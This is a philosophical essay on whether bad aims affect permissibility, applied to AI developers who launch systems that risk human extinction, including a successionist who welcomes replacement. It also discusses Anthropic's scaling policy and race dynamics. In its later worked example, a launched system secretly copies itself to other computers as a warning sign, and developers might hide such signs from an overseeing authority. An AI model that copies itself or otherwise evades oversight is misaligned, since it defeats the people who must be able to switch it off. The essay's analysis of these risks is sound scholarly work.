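1. A bad aim matters morally only because it puts the agent at fault.
2. Whether an agent would be at fault in doing something is irrelevant to whether the agent may do it.
3. Therefore a bad aim is irrelevant to whether the agent may do it.

The second premise is plausible, because fault and wrongness can each occur without the other. A person with a complete excuse can act wrongly without being at fault, and the man who visits his dying aunt only for her money is at fault even though the visit is permissible.

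The first premise is the weak one. As Markoč argues, defenders of double effect can say that a bad aim makes both the act wrong and the agent blameworthy, without saying that the act is wrong because the agent is blameworthy. Similarly, a virus can cause a fever and a rash without the fever causing the rash. Thomson's premise rules out this position, so nobody who believes that aims bear directly on permissibility has reason to accept the premise.

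Cavanaugh goes too far the other way. He argues that because acting is what agents do, a defect in someone as an agent implies a defect in the act, just as a bad ballerina dances badly. The vengeful doctor is gravely defective as an agent, so her injection must be gravely defective too, and he concludes that it is impermissible. But an act can be bad in some way and still be permissible, as the nephew's mean-spirited visit is. Cavanaugh needs to explain why a worse motive would make such an act impermissible.

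Markoč also tested Thomson's diagnosis in a small online survey. He asked 50 people about a bomber who flies an otherwise justified raid with a bad intention, and 72% said the bombing was impermissible. He warned another group not to confuse permissibility with blame or character, and 54% still said so. If people were merely confusing the two questions, the warning should have made a much bigger difference. It may have made none, since a gap of that size between such small groups could be chance. The samples were also not representative.

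Scanlon raises another doubt, taken from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. People's ultimate aims clearly reflect on their character, and so does what they will put up with to achieve them. It is less clear that using a harm as a means shows someone to be worse than accepting the same harm as a side effect. If the terror bomber is no more callous than the tactical bomber, we can't explain why people condemn his raid by saying that they confuse it with his character.

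This doubt arises for the land-clearer, who wants people gone only because they are in the way, but not for a successionist who wants extinction for its own sake. The successionist's ultimate end, like the vengeful doctor's, shows him to be a bad person, so someone who condemned his launch might well be reacting to him rather than to the launch.

### Acts that somebody could do for a good reason

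FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that Thomson has misunderstood how intention enters into double effect. He distinguishes a type of act, such as bombing a certain factory, from a token, such as one pilot's bombing of it on one night. Thomson takes the doctrine to be about what that pilot intends. FitzPatrick thinks it is about whether the type of act has an adequate justification. It does if someone could pursue a sufficiently worthy end by acting in that way, without intending anything illicit as a means.

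This version of the doctrine reaches the same verdicts as Thomson. The pilot doesn't have to look inward, because a good pilot could bomb the factory to win the war. The vengeful doctor may inject, because a kind doctor could inject to relieve pain. And if the reluctant risk-taker may launch for the cures, the successionist may launch too. FitzPatrick has defended double effect by giving up the claim that would make one of these launches permissible and the other impermissible.

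His version would still forbid some launches. One example is the launch of a system whose only benefit would be that AI systems flourish on the land and energy freed by people's deaths. Nobody could launch it for that benefit without intending the deaths as a means, so it would ordinarily be wrong for anyone to launch it.

In *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, Frugé (2019) objects that possible good aims have no priority over possible bad ones. If a raid is permissible because someone could fly it for a good reason, it should also be impermissible because someone could fly it for a bad reason. Most raids could be flown for either kind of reason, so they would be both permissible and impermissible. Frugé considers whether good aims might be closer to reality in some sense, but when the actual pilot is malicious, the bad aim is closer. He also thinks that if a good person's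 possible reasons count in favour of an act, a bad person's possible reasons should count against it.

FitzPatrick can answer that someone could do almost anything for a bad reason. A nurse might feed a prisoner to keep him alive for more torture, but that possibility does not make it wrong to feed prisoners. An act needs only one adequate justification, however many bad reasons there are for doing it. Similarly, a passenger with a valid train ticket may travel even if she also has expired ones.

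But this answer gives possible aims a smaller role in explaining what is permissible. The ordinary raid's military value and the lack of a less harmful alternative justify it, and Thomson could cite those facts without mentioning anyone's intentions. Markoč similarly complains that versions of the doctrine that appeal to possible intentions abandon the idea that intentions are relevant to permissibility.

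### Must the world wait for a kinder lab?

Suppose the successionist's system is the only one ready, and a reluctant developer could permissibly launch it. If the successionist's aim makes it wrong for him to launch it, it seems that people with curable diseases, like the patient waiting for a kinder doctor, must wait until a lab with better motives catches up, and many of them will die first.

McMahan can avoid this result because he thinks other people have little reason to prevent an act that is wrong only because of its aim. He imagines that Alfred's cure is so rare and expensive that nobody could require him to give it up. Alfred still thinks it is poison and plans to use it on his wife. McMahan says we should encourage him, even though Alfred will be acting impermissibly, believing that he is murdering her. Thomson had written that if the act were impermissible, we ought to be ashamed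 of even wanting him to do it. McMahan replies that morality requires us not to act with wrongful intentions, but does not similarly require us to stop others from doing so.

McMahan makes the same point with a military commander who correctly judges that a raid is justified even though it will destroy a children's hospital. One available pilot has the right intention but is incompetent, and would probably be shot down or miss. The other would almost certainly succeed, but would fly only in order to destroy the hospital and terrorise the enemy. McMahan thinks the commander is permitted to send the competent pilot, even though that pilot will then act wrongly.

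The commander has some reasons not to. The pilot will stain his own moral record, being killed wrongfully may be worse for the victims, and a wrongful killing may be a worse event than a justified one. McMahan thinks the importance of the mission outweighs these reasons. He would save 101 people from stumbling off a cliff rather than save 100 others from a murderer about to push them off. He would make the same choice even if the accident threatened only 100 deaths and one broken leg.

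Now suppose a government can pay for the launch of one of two finished systems, which offer the same cures. The reluctant developer's system carries a 12% chance of killing everyone and the successionist's carries 10%. The difference is 160 million expected deaths. If either launch is permissible at all, McMahan's reasoning favours paying the successionist, since his bad aim weighs much less than those deaths. His aim could break a tie if the risks were equal. A regulator could therefore believe that aims affect permissibility and still license the successionist's system. (The choice would be harder if the labs were still building, because a lab that wanted replacement might behave differently along the way.)

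The commander orders the raid, so one might object that he does more than fail to prevent a wrong. McMahan answers that commanders are responsible for what their subordinates do, while the subordinates are responsible for their own intentions. This answer is easier to accept if the commander's own aim is good. A government that chose the successionist because his system was safer would be aiming at the cures, but an official who chose him because she shared his hopes would be acting on a wrongful intention of her own.

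So McMahan doesn't have to make the patients wait, but his view has an awkward consequence. He would tell the successionist to launch for the sake of the cures or not at all. If the successionist can't make himself care about the cures, he can comply only by not launching, and the government that needs his system has reason to hope he ignores the advice.

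## Scanlon's argument: choosing an act and judging how it was chosen

McMahan advises the successionist to launch for the sake of the cures or not at all, which assumes that the successionist can choose his reason for launching. T. M. Scanlon thinks nobody can make that kind of choice. He agrees with Thomson that the successionist may launch if the reluctant risk-taker may. He also uses his general theory of what makes acts wrong to explain why so many people find the doctrine of double effect convincing.

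### Principles that no one could reasonably reject

Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that no one could reasonably reject. We test a principle by asking how different people would fare if everyone followed it, and whether any of them would have an objection strong enough to justify rejecting it, given the burdens the alternatives would place on others.

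Scanlon applies the test to promises (Scanlon and Dancy). Anyone who needed to rely on a promise could reasonably reject a principle that let people break their promises whenever they liked, and anyone who made promises could reasonably reject one that required keeping them however great the burden. A principle that passes the test therefore includes exceptions. Whether a burden on the person who promised justifies an exception depends on its size and on other things, such as whether he could have foreseen it. Scanlon doubts that anyone could list all the exceptions in advance. We have to work them out by thinking about what the principle is for.

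Scanlon asks whether the principle against killing, properly understood, contains an exception for killing one person to help others. He doesn't see this as a conflict between a duty to help people and a weightier duty not to kill them.

A critic may suspect that using the word "reasonably" assumes moral beliefs that the theory was supposed to explain. Scanlon (2025), in *Morality and Responsibility*, writes that he is still struggling with how much moral content the reasons for rejecting principles already have. The problem matters here because he has to say which benefits can justify killing people.

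### Guiding a choice and criticising it

We can use a principle to decide what to do, or to criticise how someone decided. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon calls these the deliberative and critical uses, and he thinks people who accept double effect have confused the two.

In Scanlon's example, someone breaks a promise because breaking it pays better. We might tell him afterwards that he was wrong to treat the money as a good enough reason. But if he had asked us beforehand why he shouldn't take the money, we would have told him that he had promised, not that he would be aiming at his own profit. The promise makes the act wrong, and the selfish motive is a fault in how he decided.

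His motive is a fault only because the promise had already determined what he should do. If the other person had released him from the promise, he could have taken the better-paid option for the money and nobody would have objected.

Cavanaugh (2014), in *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, notes that Scanlon's diagnosis is narrower than Thomson's. Thomson thinks people confuse a wrong act with a bad person, while Scanlon thinks they confuse it with faulty decision-making. The change helps with Bennett's doubt about whether terror bombers are worse people than tactical bombers, because a terror bomber can be no more callous than a tactical bomber and still reason badly about what justifies a raid.

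Markoč replies that Scanlon assumes the question "May I do this?" must have a plain yes-or-no answer. A defender of double effect could answer yes for one aim and no for another, as Wedgwood would answer Thomson's pilot. Such a defender believes that morality includes reasons against acting for certain ends. She hasn't confused a pilot's actual reasons with the reasons that bear on what he may do. To refute her, Scanlon has to show either that we can explain the difficult cases without such reasons or that there couldn't be any, and he tries to show both.

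### Medicine, organs and bombs

Scanlon starts with two cases. In the first, a hospital has enough medicine to cure either five patients or one patient whose illness is more advanced. In the second, five patients need organs, and a doctor could supply them by killing a man who has come in for a check-up. Everyone agrees that the doctors in the first case may save the five, but that the doctor in the second may not kill the man.

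The hard case combines the two. A patient will die without a medicine that the hospital has in stock. Nobody else needs it, but five other patients need organs, and his would save them if he died soon. Everyone Scanlon discussed the case with thought the doctor had to treat him. Yet if she withheld the medicine, she would be leaving one patient untreated so that five could live, just as the doctors did in the shortage.

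Double effect explains the difference by saying that the one patient's death is a side effect in the shortage, while in the organ case the doctor aims at it. Scanlon found this immediately appealing, but he thinks there is a better explanation. On his account, we must save people when we easily can, unless others need the same medicine. There is no similar exception for when others need the patient's body, because it would treat our bodies as resources to which everyone has an equal claim, and any of us could reasonably reject that.

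On this argument, the doctor who withholds the medicine acts wrongly because nothing justifies leaving her patient to die. We can say so without knowing her aim. By the same reasoning, a doctor in the shortage who treats the five acts permissibly because they need the medicine, even if she treats them so that the one patient, whom she hates, will die.

Scanlon uses another example to show that this does not depend on doctors' special duties. A driver hears on the radio that a car carrying urgent medicine for a patient has stalled nearby, and he could easily restart it. He is not permitted to drive home instead so that the patient will die and five strangers can have the organs.

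Scanlon treats bombing in the same way. In war, people may use deadly force that would normally be forbidden, but only for a military advantage, and only if the harm to civilians is as small as possible and in proportion to that advantage. Destroying a munitions plant counts as a military advantage, but frightening the public by killing civilians doesn't. If a raid would do both, Scanlon says we should judge it "considered as a raid on the plant alone".

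Suppose destroying the plant is important enough to justify up to 100 civilian deaths. Then a raid that will kill 80 is permissible even if the pilot flies it to terrify the survivors, and a raid that will kill 150 is wrong even if the pilot cares only about the plant. The second raid is still wrong if the terror it causes would shorten the war.

Cavanaugh finds it ad hoc to deny that terror can be a military advantage. Churchill and Arthur Harris, who directed the bombing of German cities in the Second World War, saw terror mainly as a way of fighting the enemy. The laws of war repeatedly forbid attacks on civilians, presumably because armies find such attacks useful. Pomona College's *Scanlon on Intentions* (2019), a set of course notes, raises the same doubt, since getting the other side to surrender is surely an advantage. Scanlon can't reply that only permissible advantages count, because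 his principle was supposed to determine which advantages are permissible.

Scanlon's best answer is the one he gives about organs. He suggests that, except in self-defence, what others would gain from people's deaths can't justify killing them without their consent. A government's surrender is a gain of that kind when it is brought about by killing civilians to frighten the government.

Scanlon admits that he has no full defence of this rule, and one of Thomson's examples suggests that it may be too strict. In the example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will hit one person. The side track loops back, so the trolley would still kill the five if that person's body didn't stop it. Scanlon and Thomson think the bystander may divert the trolley, even though the five are saved only because it hits the one.

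McMahan has never shared the intuition that the bystander may divert the trolley in the loop case. He imagines that she diverts it and then finds that she has time to free the person on the side track, but leaves him there because she needs his body to stop the trolley. McMahan sees no important difference between leaving him there and pushing a man in front of the trolley. He thinks she would have to free him, and that if so, she could hardly have been permitted to send the trolley towards him. If McMahan is right, Scanlon loses the loop as a counterexample to double effect, but his own rule becomes easier to defend.

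### The launch considered for its cures alone

Scanlon's account implies that either developer in the matched pair may launch if and only if the benefits that other people must recognise justify the risk. Cures for major diseases are clearly benefits of that kind. If they are large enough to justify a 10% chance of replacement, both developers may launch, even though the successionist does so for a terrible reason. Otherwise, both act wrongly, and the reluctant risk-taker can't defend herself by saying that she hoped everyone would live.

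Scanlon's rule also excludes the benefit that the land-clearer has in mind. AI systems might have wonderful lives using the land and energy that people's deaths would free, but they would gain from those deaths as the five patients would gain from the organs. If the cures fell just short of justifying the risk, nobody could make up the shortfall by adding the value of an AI civilisation on an emptied planet, not even a developer who never wanted the planet emptied. The enthusiast hopes that AI systems will flourish alongside living people. Those systems wouldn't gain from anyone's death, so the rule allows that benefit to count, whatever it is worth.

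Like FitzPatrick, Scanlon can therefore condemn a launch whose only benefit is replacement. He and traditional defenders of double effect disagree about the successionist only when the cures would justify the launch anyway.

Scanlon allows aims to matter indirectly, for example when they show what a developer will do next or when other people have cooperated with him because they misunderstood what he wanted. But the two developers have no control after the launch, and the case as described does not involve either of them misleading anyone.

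### Can people choose their reasons?

Scanlon admitted in 2000 that explaining these cases without appealing to intentions didn't show that intentions never make an act wrong. Showing that would take a more general argument, which he gives in *Moral Dimensions*.

He imagines a woman who could rescue a man she hates. She would be happy for him to die, but not yet, because his heir is her opponent in a bitter political contest and would spend the inheritance on the campaign. So she rescues him. A defender of double effect might say that she should have rescued him for the right reason. Scanlon replies that she couldn't choose to do that. His argument runs roughly as follows:

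1. Questions of permissibility apply only to alternatives that an agent can choose between.
2. People can't choose what to see as a reason.
3. People can act for a reason only if they see it as one.
4. Therefore people can't choose which reasons to act for, and it can't be impermissible to act for one reason rather than another.

The second step is plausible. If someone offered you a fortune to regard the number of blades of grass on your lawn as a reason to get up in the morning, you could get up, but you couldn't regard the number as a reason. Scanlon accepts that we decide what counts as a reason and are responsible for what we decide. But he thinks this kind of deciding is a matter of judgement and lacks the "free play" of a choice.

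Pruss (2020), in *Reasons as construals*, suspects that the argument equivocates on the phrase "reasons I take myself to have". The phrase could cover everything someone recognises as counting in favour of an act, or only the considerations she acts on. The successionist knows what the cures would do for people, and he may even recognise them as an excellent reason to launch while still launching only for the sake of replacement. In that case he does not need to choose to see the cures as a reason, because he already does.

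Scanlon denies that people can choose which of the reasons they see to act on. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, questions this, at least for someone who thinks two aims equally reasonable. A person might be wondering whether to humiliate an acquaintance for fun or to teach him a lesson, and have no view about which is the better reason. It is hard to see why this person couldn't choose one of them. Lillehammer notes that Scanlon seems to allow a choice between reasons that a person regards as sufficient. If so, a successionist who thought the cures were a sufficient reason to launch could choose to launch for that reason.

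A successionist who saw no value in the cures couldn't simply choose to see it. McMahan agrees with this, but points out that the successionist only needs a reason that isn't wrongful, even if it isn't a good one. For example, it is permissible to refrain from theft purely out of fear of prison. Nor is it wrong for the woman in Scanlon's story to save a man's life in order to keep money away from a rival's campaign. By this standard, a successionist who cared nothing for the sick could still launch in order to sell them the cures.

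McMahan also argues that Scanlon's first step leads to an absurd result. Suppose a man could easily and safely save a stranger's life. Nobody will thank or admire him, so the only reason to save her is that she will otherwise die, and he doesn't see that as a reason. He can't choose to act for the only reason there is, so it seems he can't choose to save her. On Scanlon's view, it then can't be impermissible for him to let her die, although it plainly is.

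Scanlon might answer that the callous man can choose to save her because he would do it if he saw her need as a reason. But in that sense, the successionist can also choose to launch for the sake of the cures, because he would do so if he saw their value. If "can choose" means something stricter, the callous man couldn't choose to save her, so he has done nothing impermissible. Scanlon's argument therefore requires a loose sense of "can choose" for acts and a strict one for reasons, and it isn't clear what would justify the difference.

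McMahan doesn't see why permissibility should depend on what people can choose rather than on what they can decide after enough thought. We condemn the callous man because he failed to think in a way he could have, which should have led him to help. *Can we choose our reasons?* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2008) makes a similar comparison with belief. We think people ought to believe what their evidence supports, although nobody can believe things at will. Thinking takes time, so advice about aims was no use to Markoč's bomber, who had to fly at once. A developer who spends years building a system has plenty of time to think about why he is building it.

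Lillehammer asks why permissibility should depend on free choice. A follower of Kant might say that people deserve blame only for what they freely choose, and that only blameworthy acts can be impermissible. Scanlon can't say this, because he thinks people can be blameworthy for attitudes they don't control. He argues instead that we ask what is permissible in order to choose what to do, so a rule about things we can't choose wouldn't help us.

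Lillehammer also objects that the argument proves too much. We decide on means by judging them, just as we decide on ends. If judging something rules out choosing it, nobody chooses the means to an end, and nothing people do as a means could be impermissible. Cavanaugh thinks this objection doesn't apply to Scanlon's view, because Scanlon's agents can always choose not to act.

But if people can always choose not to act, the successionist can obey a rule that forbids launching an AI system in order to kill everyone, by leaving the system switched off. The rule guides his choice even if he can't change what he sees as a reason. Scanlon's argument can show at most that obeying such a rule sometimes leaves somebody without help they need, which the badly motivated agent would have given.

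Cavanaugh thinks this drawback matters mainly when the act is obligatory, as a rescue is. Defenders of double effect usually discuss optional acts, such as bombing a factory. He would tell Scanlon's hateful rescuer to go ahead. Her act would be permissible, and even obligatory, but also "wrong, bent, defective, and bad". If "permissible" means that she may do it, Cavanaugh accepts Scanlon's verdict on the rescue and disagrees with him only about optional acts. The launch looks optional, unless sick people have such a strong claim to the cures that a developer is obliged to risk everyone's life to provide them.

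### Is the appeal of double effect an illusion?

Even if the argument from choice fails, Scanlon could be right that people accept double effect because they mistake faulty decisions for wrong acts. *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Wołk, 2025) describes Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's test of this explanation, which compares two bombers. The altruistic terror bomber would make money from her raid but considers that irrelevant. She bombs civilians only to end the war and keep the total number of civilian deaths as low as possible. The selfish tactical bomber bombs an ammunition factory. He doesn't care about civilians or about ending the war, and flies only because he will make the same amount of money as she would.

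His decision seems more faulty than hers. If supporters of double effect were mistaking faulty decisions for wrong acts, we would expect them to condemn his raid more readily than hers. But their special objection is to her raid, because she aims at civilian deaths and he doesn't.

Wołk says that the selfish bomber is the better deliberator, because he ends up doing something permissible, and that the altruist doesn't deliberate at all. This can't be right, because she has thought about how many people will die and has disregarded her own profit. If Wołk were right, the example would also no longer count against Scanlon's diagnosis, which predicts that supporters of double effect will condemn the raid that came from the worse decision.

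Scanlon has a better reply. He could say that one particular fault confuses people, namely treating the effects of killing civilians as a justification for killing them. The altruist commits this fault, and the selfish bomber, though callous, doesn't. But this fault is almost the same as intending the deaths as a means, so the diagnosis comes close to the claim that people condemn the raid because of the bomber's intention. Supporters of double effect would accept that claim, and the diagnosis gives no independent evidence that people are confused.

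We can imagine a similar pair of developers. One launches for the share price and doesn't care who dies. The other has turned down a fortune, and launches because she believes the universe would contain far less suffering if AI systems replaced us. Only her launch faces the special objection from double effect. Someone who accepts that objection can hardly be reacting to greed or indifference, since those are the first developer's faults.

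Most of Scanlon's examples involve harm as a means. Lillehammer thinks harm as an end is harder for Scanlon to deal with, and imagines a punitive bomber who kills civilians purely to exterminate them. Someone could consider tactical and terror bombing equally permissible and still think the punitive bomber's raid is wrong. In another of Lillehammer's examples, someone tells a man's friends, in front of him, about his failure in a talent competition, purely to humiliate him. Scanlon might say this is wrong because it makes the victim worse off or puts him unfairly under someone's control. But the attempt to humiliate him still seems wrong even if he has grown used to such treatment and doesn't care.

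The successionist who wants extinction for its own sake is like the punitive bomber, but on a much larger scale, so an adequate account has to deal with such cases. But Lillehammer's examples aren't decisive. Anyone who suspects that we are reacting to the successionist rather than to his act will suspect the same about the punitive bomber. And humiliation, unlike a secret wish for extinction, depends on how two people interact.

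Wedgwood objects that *Moral Dimensions* attacks only the absolute form of the doctrine. *Degrees of Double Effect* (Wedgwood 2009) defends a weaker form, on which bringing about a bad result is worse, other things being equal, if one intends it. If the cures only just justified the reluctant risk-taker's launch, the successionist's bad aim could be enough to make his own launch wrong. If the cures were far more than enough, both launches might be permissible.

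Wołk concludes that Scanlon's criticism is valid, but only against the absolute doctrine. That underestimates the argument from choice, which would also defeat moderate versions if it worked. If permissibility never depends on people's reasons, a bad aim can't count against an act even slightly. A moderate can answer Scanlon's counterexamples more easily. Someone who holds Wedgwood's version could say the bystander may divert the trolley round the loop because saving five people outweighs the extra badness of aiming at one death.

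Wedgwood also complains that Scanlon conflates intention and motivation. Wołk replies that Scanlon had already discussed desires and emotions in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), where he says that desires influence what strikes us as a reason. In one of the book's examples, a man decides before a party that the pleasures of drinking don't justify more than two glasses of wine. At the party he drinks more for the sake of those pleasures, although he still thinks they don't justify it.

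The example seems to help Wedgwood more than Scanlon. The man's judgement of his reasons stays the same while their effect on him changes, so someone's judgement about which reasons are good enough doesn't determine which ones he will act on. And if intention and motivation differ, the argument from choice is somewhat weaker. The successionist may be unable to feel compassion for the sick, but he could still adopt the aim of curing them, just as a surgeon can aim to save a patient she dislikes.

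Moschella complains more broadly that critics such as Scanlon take double effect out of the wider moral theory it came from and then find it arbitrary. Wołk replies that professional bodies use it without that theory. The American Medical Association's guidance permits pain relief that may hasten death if the goal is to relieve suffering, and the US Defense Department's law of war manual permits some unintended harm to civilians. These documents show that people can apply the doctrine without the wider theory, but not that anyone can justify it without the theory. They also suggest how much would have to change if everyone accepted Scanlon's view. Dorf on Law's *Reconsidering Double Effect* (2016) raises the worry that a legal scholar's argument, which draws on Scanlon, might disrupt many settled and sensible doctrines of American law if it caught on.

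Wołk is more convincing when he says that contractualism doesn't depend on the case against double effect. But this also means that a contractualist could accept that intentions matter. Lillehammer argues that Scanlon hasn't ruled out that people could reasonably reject a principle that ignored what others intend in their treatment of them. To use this against the successionist, the eight billion people at risk would need an objection to his launch that they don't have to the reluctant risk-taker's. Their chance of dying is the same either way, so they would have to object to being targeted by someone trying to kill them, and explain why that gives them a complaint about the launch as well as about him.

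## How intention can matter indirectly: later conduct and broken understandings

Scanlon accepts that a developer's aims can affect what he may do, but only indirectly. In *Moral Dimensions* he says that an aim can have predictive significance, meaning that it helps us predict the results of an act, including what the agent will do next. In Lillehammer's example, someone breaks a promise to a woman in order to harm her, which gives her reason to worry about what else he will do to her. Scanlon also thinks that a person can do wrong by letting others rely on a mistaken idea of what he wants.

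The matched pair excludes both possibilities. But real developers can usually change or withdraw a system after release, and they recruit staff and raise money partly by telling people what they hope to achieve.

### The same system in different hands

Suppose that each developer can switch the system off after launching it. In 20% of launches, engineers see a warning sign, such as discovering that the system has secretly copied itself to other computers. If the developer ignores the sign, there is a 50% chance that everyone dies. Switching the system off removes the danger, and a system that shows no warning sign is safe.

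The risk a developer imposes is half the share of launches in which she would ignore the sign. A developer who never stops ignores it in 20% of launches and imposes a 10% risk. One who would stop nine times out of ten ignores it in 2% of launches and imposes a 1% risk. One who would stop three times out of ten ignores it in 14% of launches and imposes a 7% risk. With eight billion people alive, the expected deaths from launching the same system on the same day are 800 million, 80 million or 560 million, depending on which developer is in charge.

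The successionist would never stop, because he launched for a 10% chance of replacement and the sign raises his estimate of that chance to 50%. If the cures could justify a risk of at most 5%, launching would be wrong for him but permissible for the developer who would stop nine times out of ten. Scanlon can agree, because the risk is what makes the successionist's launch wrong, and his aim is only evidence of that risk. But the developer who would stop three times out of ten also acts wrongly, however sincerely she hopes that everyone survives.

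Thomson found it absurd that a pilot should have to examine his intentions to learn whether he may drop his bombs. But a developer who will have to respond to warnings does need to examine her intentions, much as a driver should ask herself whether she is too tired to drive home.

The successionist might object that he may launch the system because he could then heed the warning, and that option carries no risk. Philosophers disagree about whether people should treat their own future choices as fixed when they decide what to do now. But a man who knows that he always gets drunk at his brother's parties should leave his car at home, even though he could drive there and drink water. The successionist likewise has excellent evidence about what he will do. Anyone else deciding whether to fund or license him should certainly use that evidence.

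Suppose that an outside authority watches for the warning sign and always switches the system off when it appears. The risk is then zero whoever launched the system, so this reason for treating the developers differently disappears. The authority could license the successionist, just as McMahan's commander could send the malicious pilot. If the authority catches only four out of five warning signs and leaves the rest to the developer, a smaller difference in risk remains.

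| How often the developer stops | Risk with no outside authority | Risk if an authority catches four in five warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 2% |
| Three times in ten | 7% | 1.4% |
| Nine times in ten | 1% | 0.2% |

These figures assume that the developer can't hide the warning sign. A successionist would have a strong reason to hide it, so an authority that relied on developers to report their own warning signs would still need to know what those developers wanted.

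### How far reluctant developers would stop

Anthropic's record suggests that dreading extinction does not reliably lead a developer to stop development.

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy that tied each new level of AI capability to a set of safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

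The policy's main argument is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's blunter remark to *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

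Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Governments had moved slowly, and some safeguards that the old policy would have required might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic had also found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results.

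These reasons challenge two assumptions in the worked example. Stopping may not remove the danger if a rival carries on, and a real warning may be so unclear that people can argue for months about whether it has appeared.

The new policy's chief advocate inside the company was Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that if one company slowed down alone on unclear evidence, it would mostly look like crying wolf. He thinks a unilateral pause could someday be the best way to raise the alarm, but he doesn't want the company bound to one in advance. He also writes that the old policy put distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments. This is a real problem with promises to stop, because a developer who has promised to stop when a warning sign appears has a reason to overlook it.

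Still, a promise to stop is most useful when stopping will mean giving up a lot. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to meet the expected security requirements in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic. When the company withdrew the promise, keeping it did not yet require much sacrifice, but the company could already foresee that it would.

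Some commitments remain. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises to delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety when all of them have strong measures. In other cases, it says it "would strongly consider pausing". Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation that worries these developers most.

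Anthropic has since slowed down once without being forced to. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he said the aim was better security and alignment, that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

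A successionist would have no reason to do this, except perhaps to look trustworthy. But a planned delay tells us little about what the company would do if an alarming result arrived while a competitor was about to overtake it. Investors didn't punish the company for the delay either, as its shares closed 15.9% higher that day. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes another difference between what Amodei recommends for everyone and what his company will do alone. He wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic will try waiting 14 days.

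This suggests that we can't reliably predict a developer's conduct from her hopes for humanity unless we also know what she believes about her rivals. If she thinks that stopping would leave the future to a reckless competitor, she may continue despite a warning because she fears extinction. None of this lets us estimate how often Anthropic would stop.

### "Someone else would build it anyway"

The same belief about rivals can serve as a justification for building the system at all. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended this justification in November 2025 when he explained why he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He thought the technology had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that its medical and economic benefits did not currently justify the risk of building superintelligence. In his view, the only viable justification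 was that someone else would otherwise build it. If he is right, the cures alone probably wouldn't justify either launch in the matched pair, where there is no race.

To justify building a dangerous system, a developer has to show that her taking part makes things safer. It isn't enough that someone else would build it if she didn't, just as a hired killer can't defend himself by saying that another killer would have taken the job.

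Suppose existing developers would cause extinction in 20 out of 100 possible futures. A careful company joins them. Its system kills everyone in about one additional future, but its safety research and its influence on the others prevent extinction in six others, so the total falls to about 15. If a successionist joins instead, he prevents none. His system kills everyone in a tenth of the 80 futures that would have been safe, which raises the total to 28. The other developers' recklessness does not excuse him for the extra eight.

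The successionist's own reason for building also conflicts with this defence. He builds to make replacement more likely. If he came to believe that his system would displace a more dangerous one and so make replacement less likely, he would have reason not to build it. He could still give the argument about rivals to other people, but he couldn't consistently believe both that it was true and that building served his purpose.

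An exception is a successionist who cares a great deal about which AI systems replace us, as people who talk about a "worthy successor" do. Suppose a rival's launch carries a 20% chance of leaving the world to machines that feel nothing, and he can displace it with a system that carries a 10% chance of leaving the world to happy machines. He may prefer his own launch even though it makes extinction less likely. On Scanlon's view, he is as entitled to the defence as anyone, because fewer people can be expected to die if he builds his system.

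It is hard to establish whether any real company lowers the total risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic was founded on the theory that it could. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies copy good practices to compete for staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. But he admits that this works best for a leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

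The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers its best safety practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks the exchange is bad. Some evidence about speed comes from the independent evaluator METR, which estimated, according to ABC News, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate doesn't show how fast other companies would have moved without Anthropic, which the defence depends on.

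Carlsmith thought that Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, but he was less sure than he wanted to be. He also thought that it might at some point need to drop out of the race alone, and he wished he were more confident that it would do so despite commercial pressure. His defence of building relies on a prediction about how the company will act later, so it is weaker if the company would not stop when it should. A developer that justified joining the race by promising to be more careful than others can't later use the race as an excuse for breaking that promise.

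The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports Anthropic's own proposal for this problem, which is that developers should establish a shared way to slow down or pause. If every developer had to stop at the same warnings, none could cite the others as a reason to carry on.

### Are utilitarian staff an insider threat?

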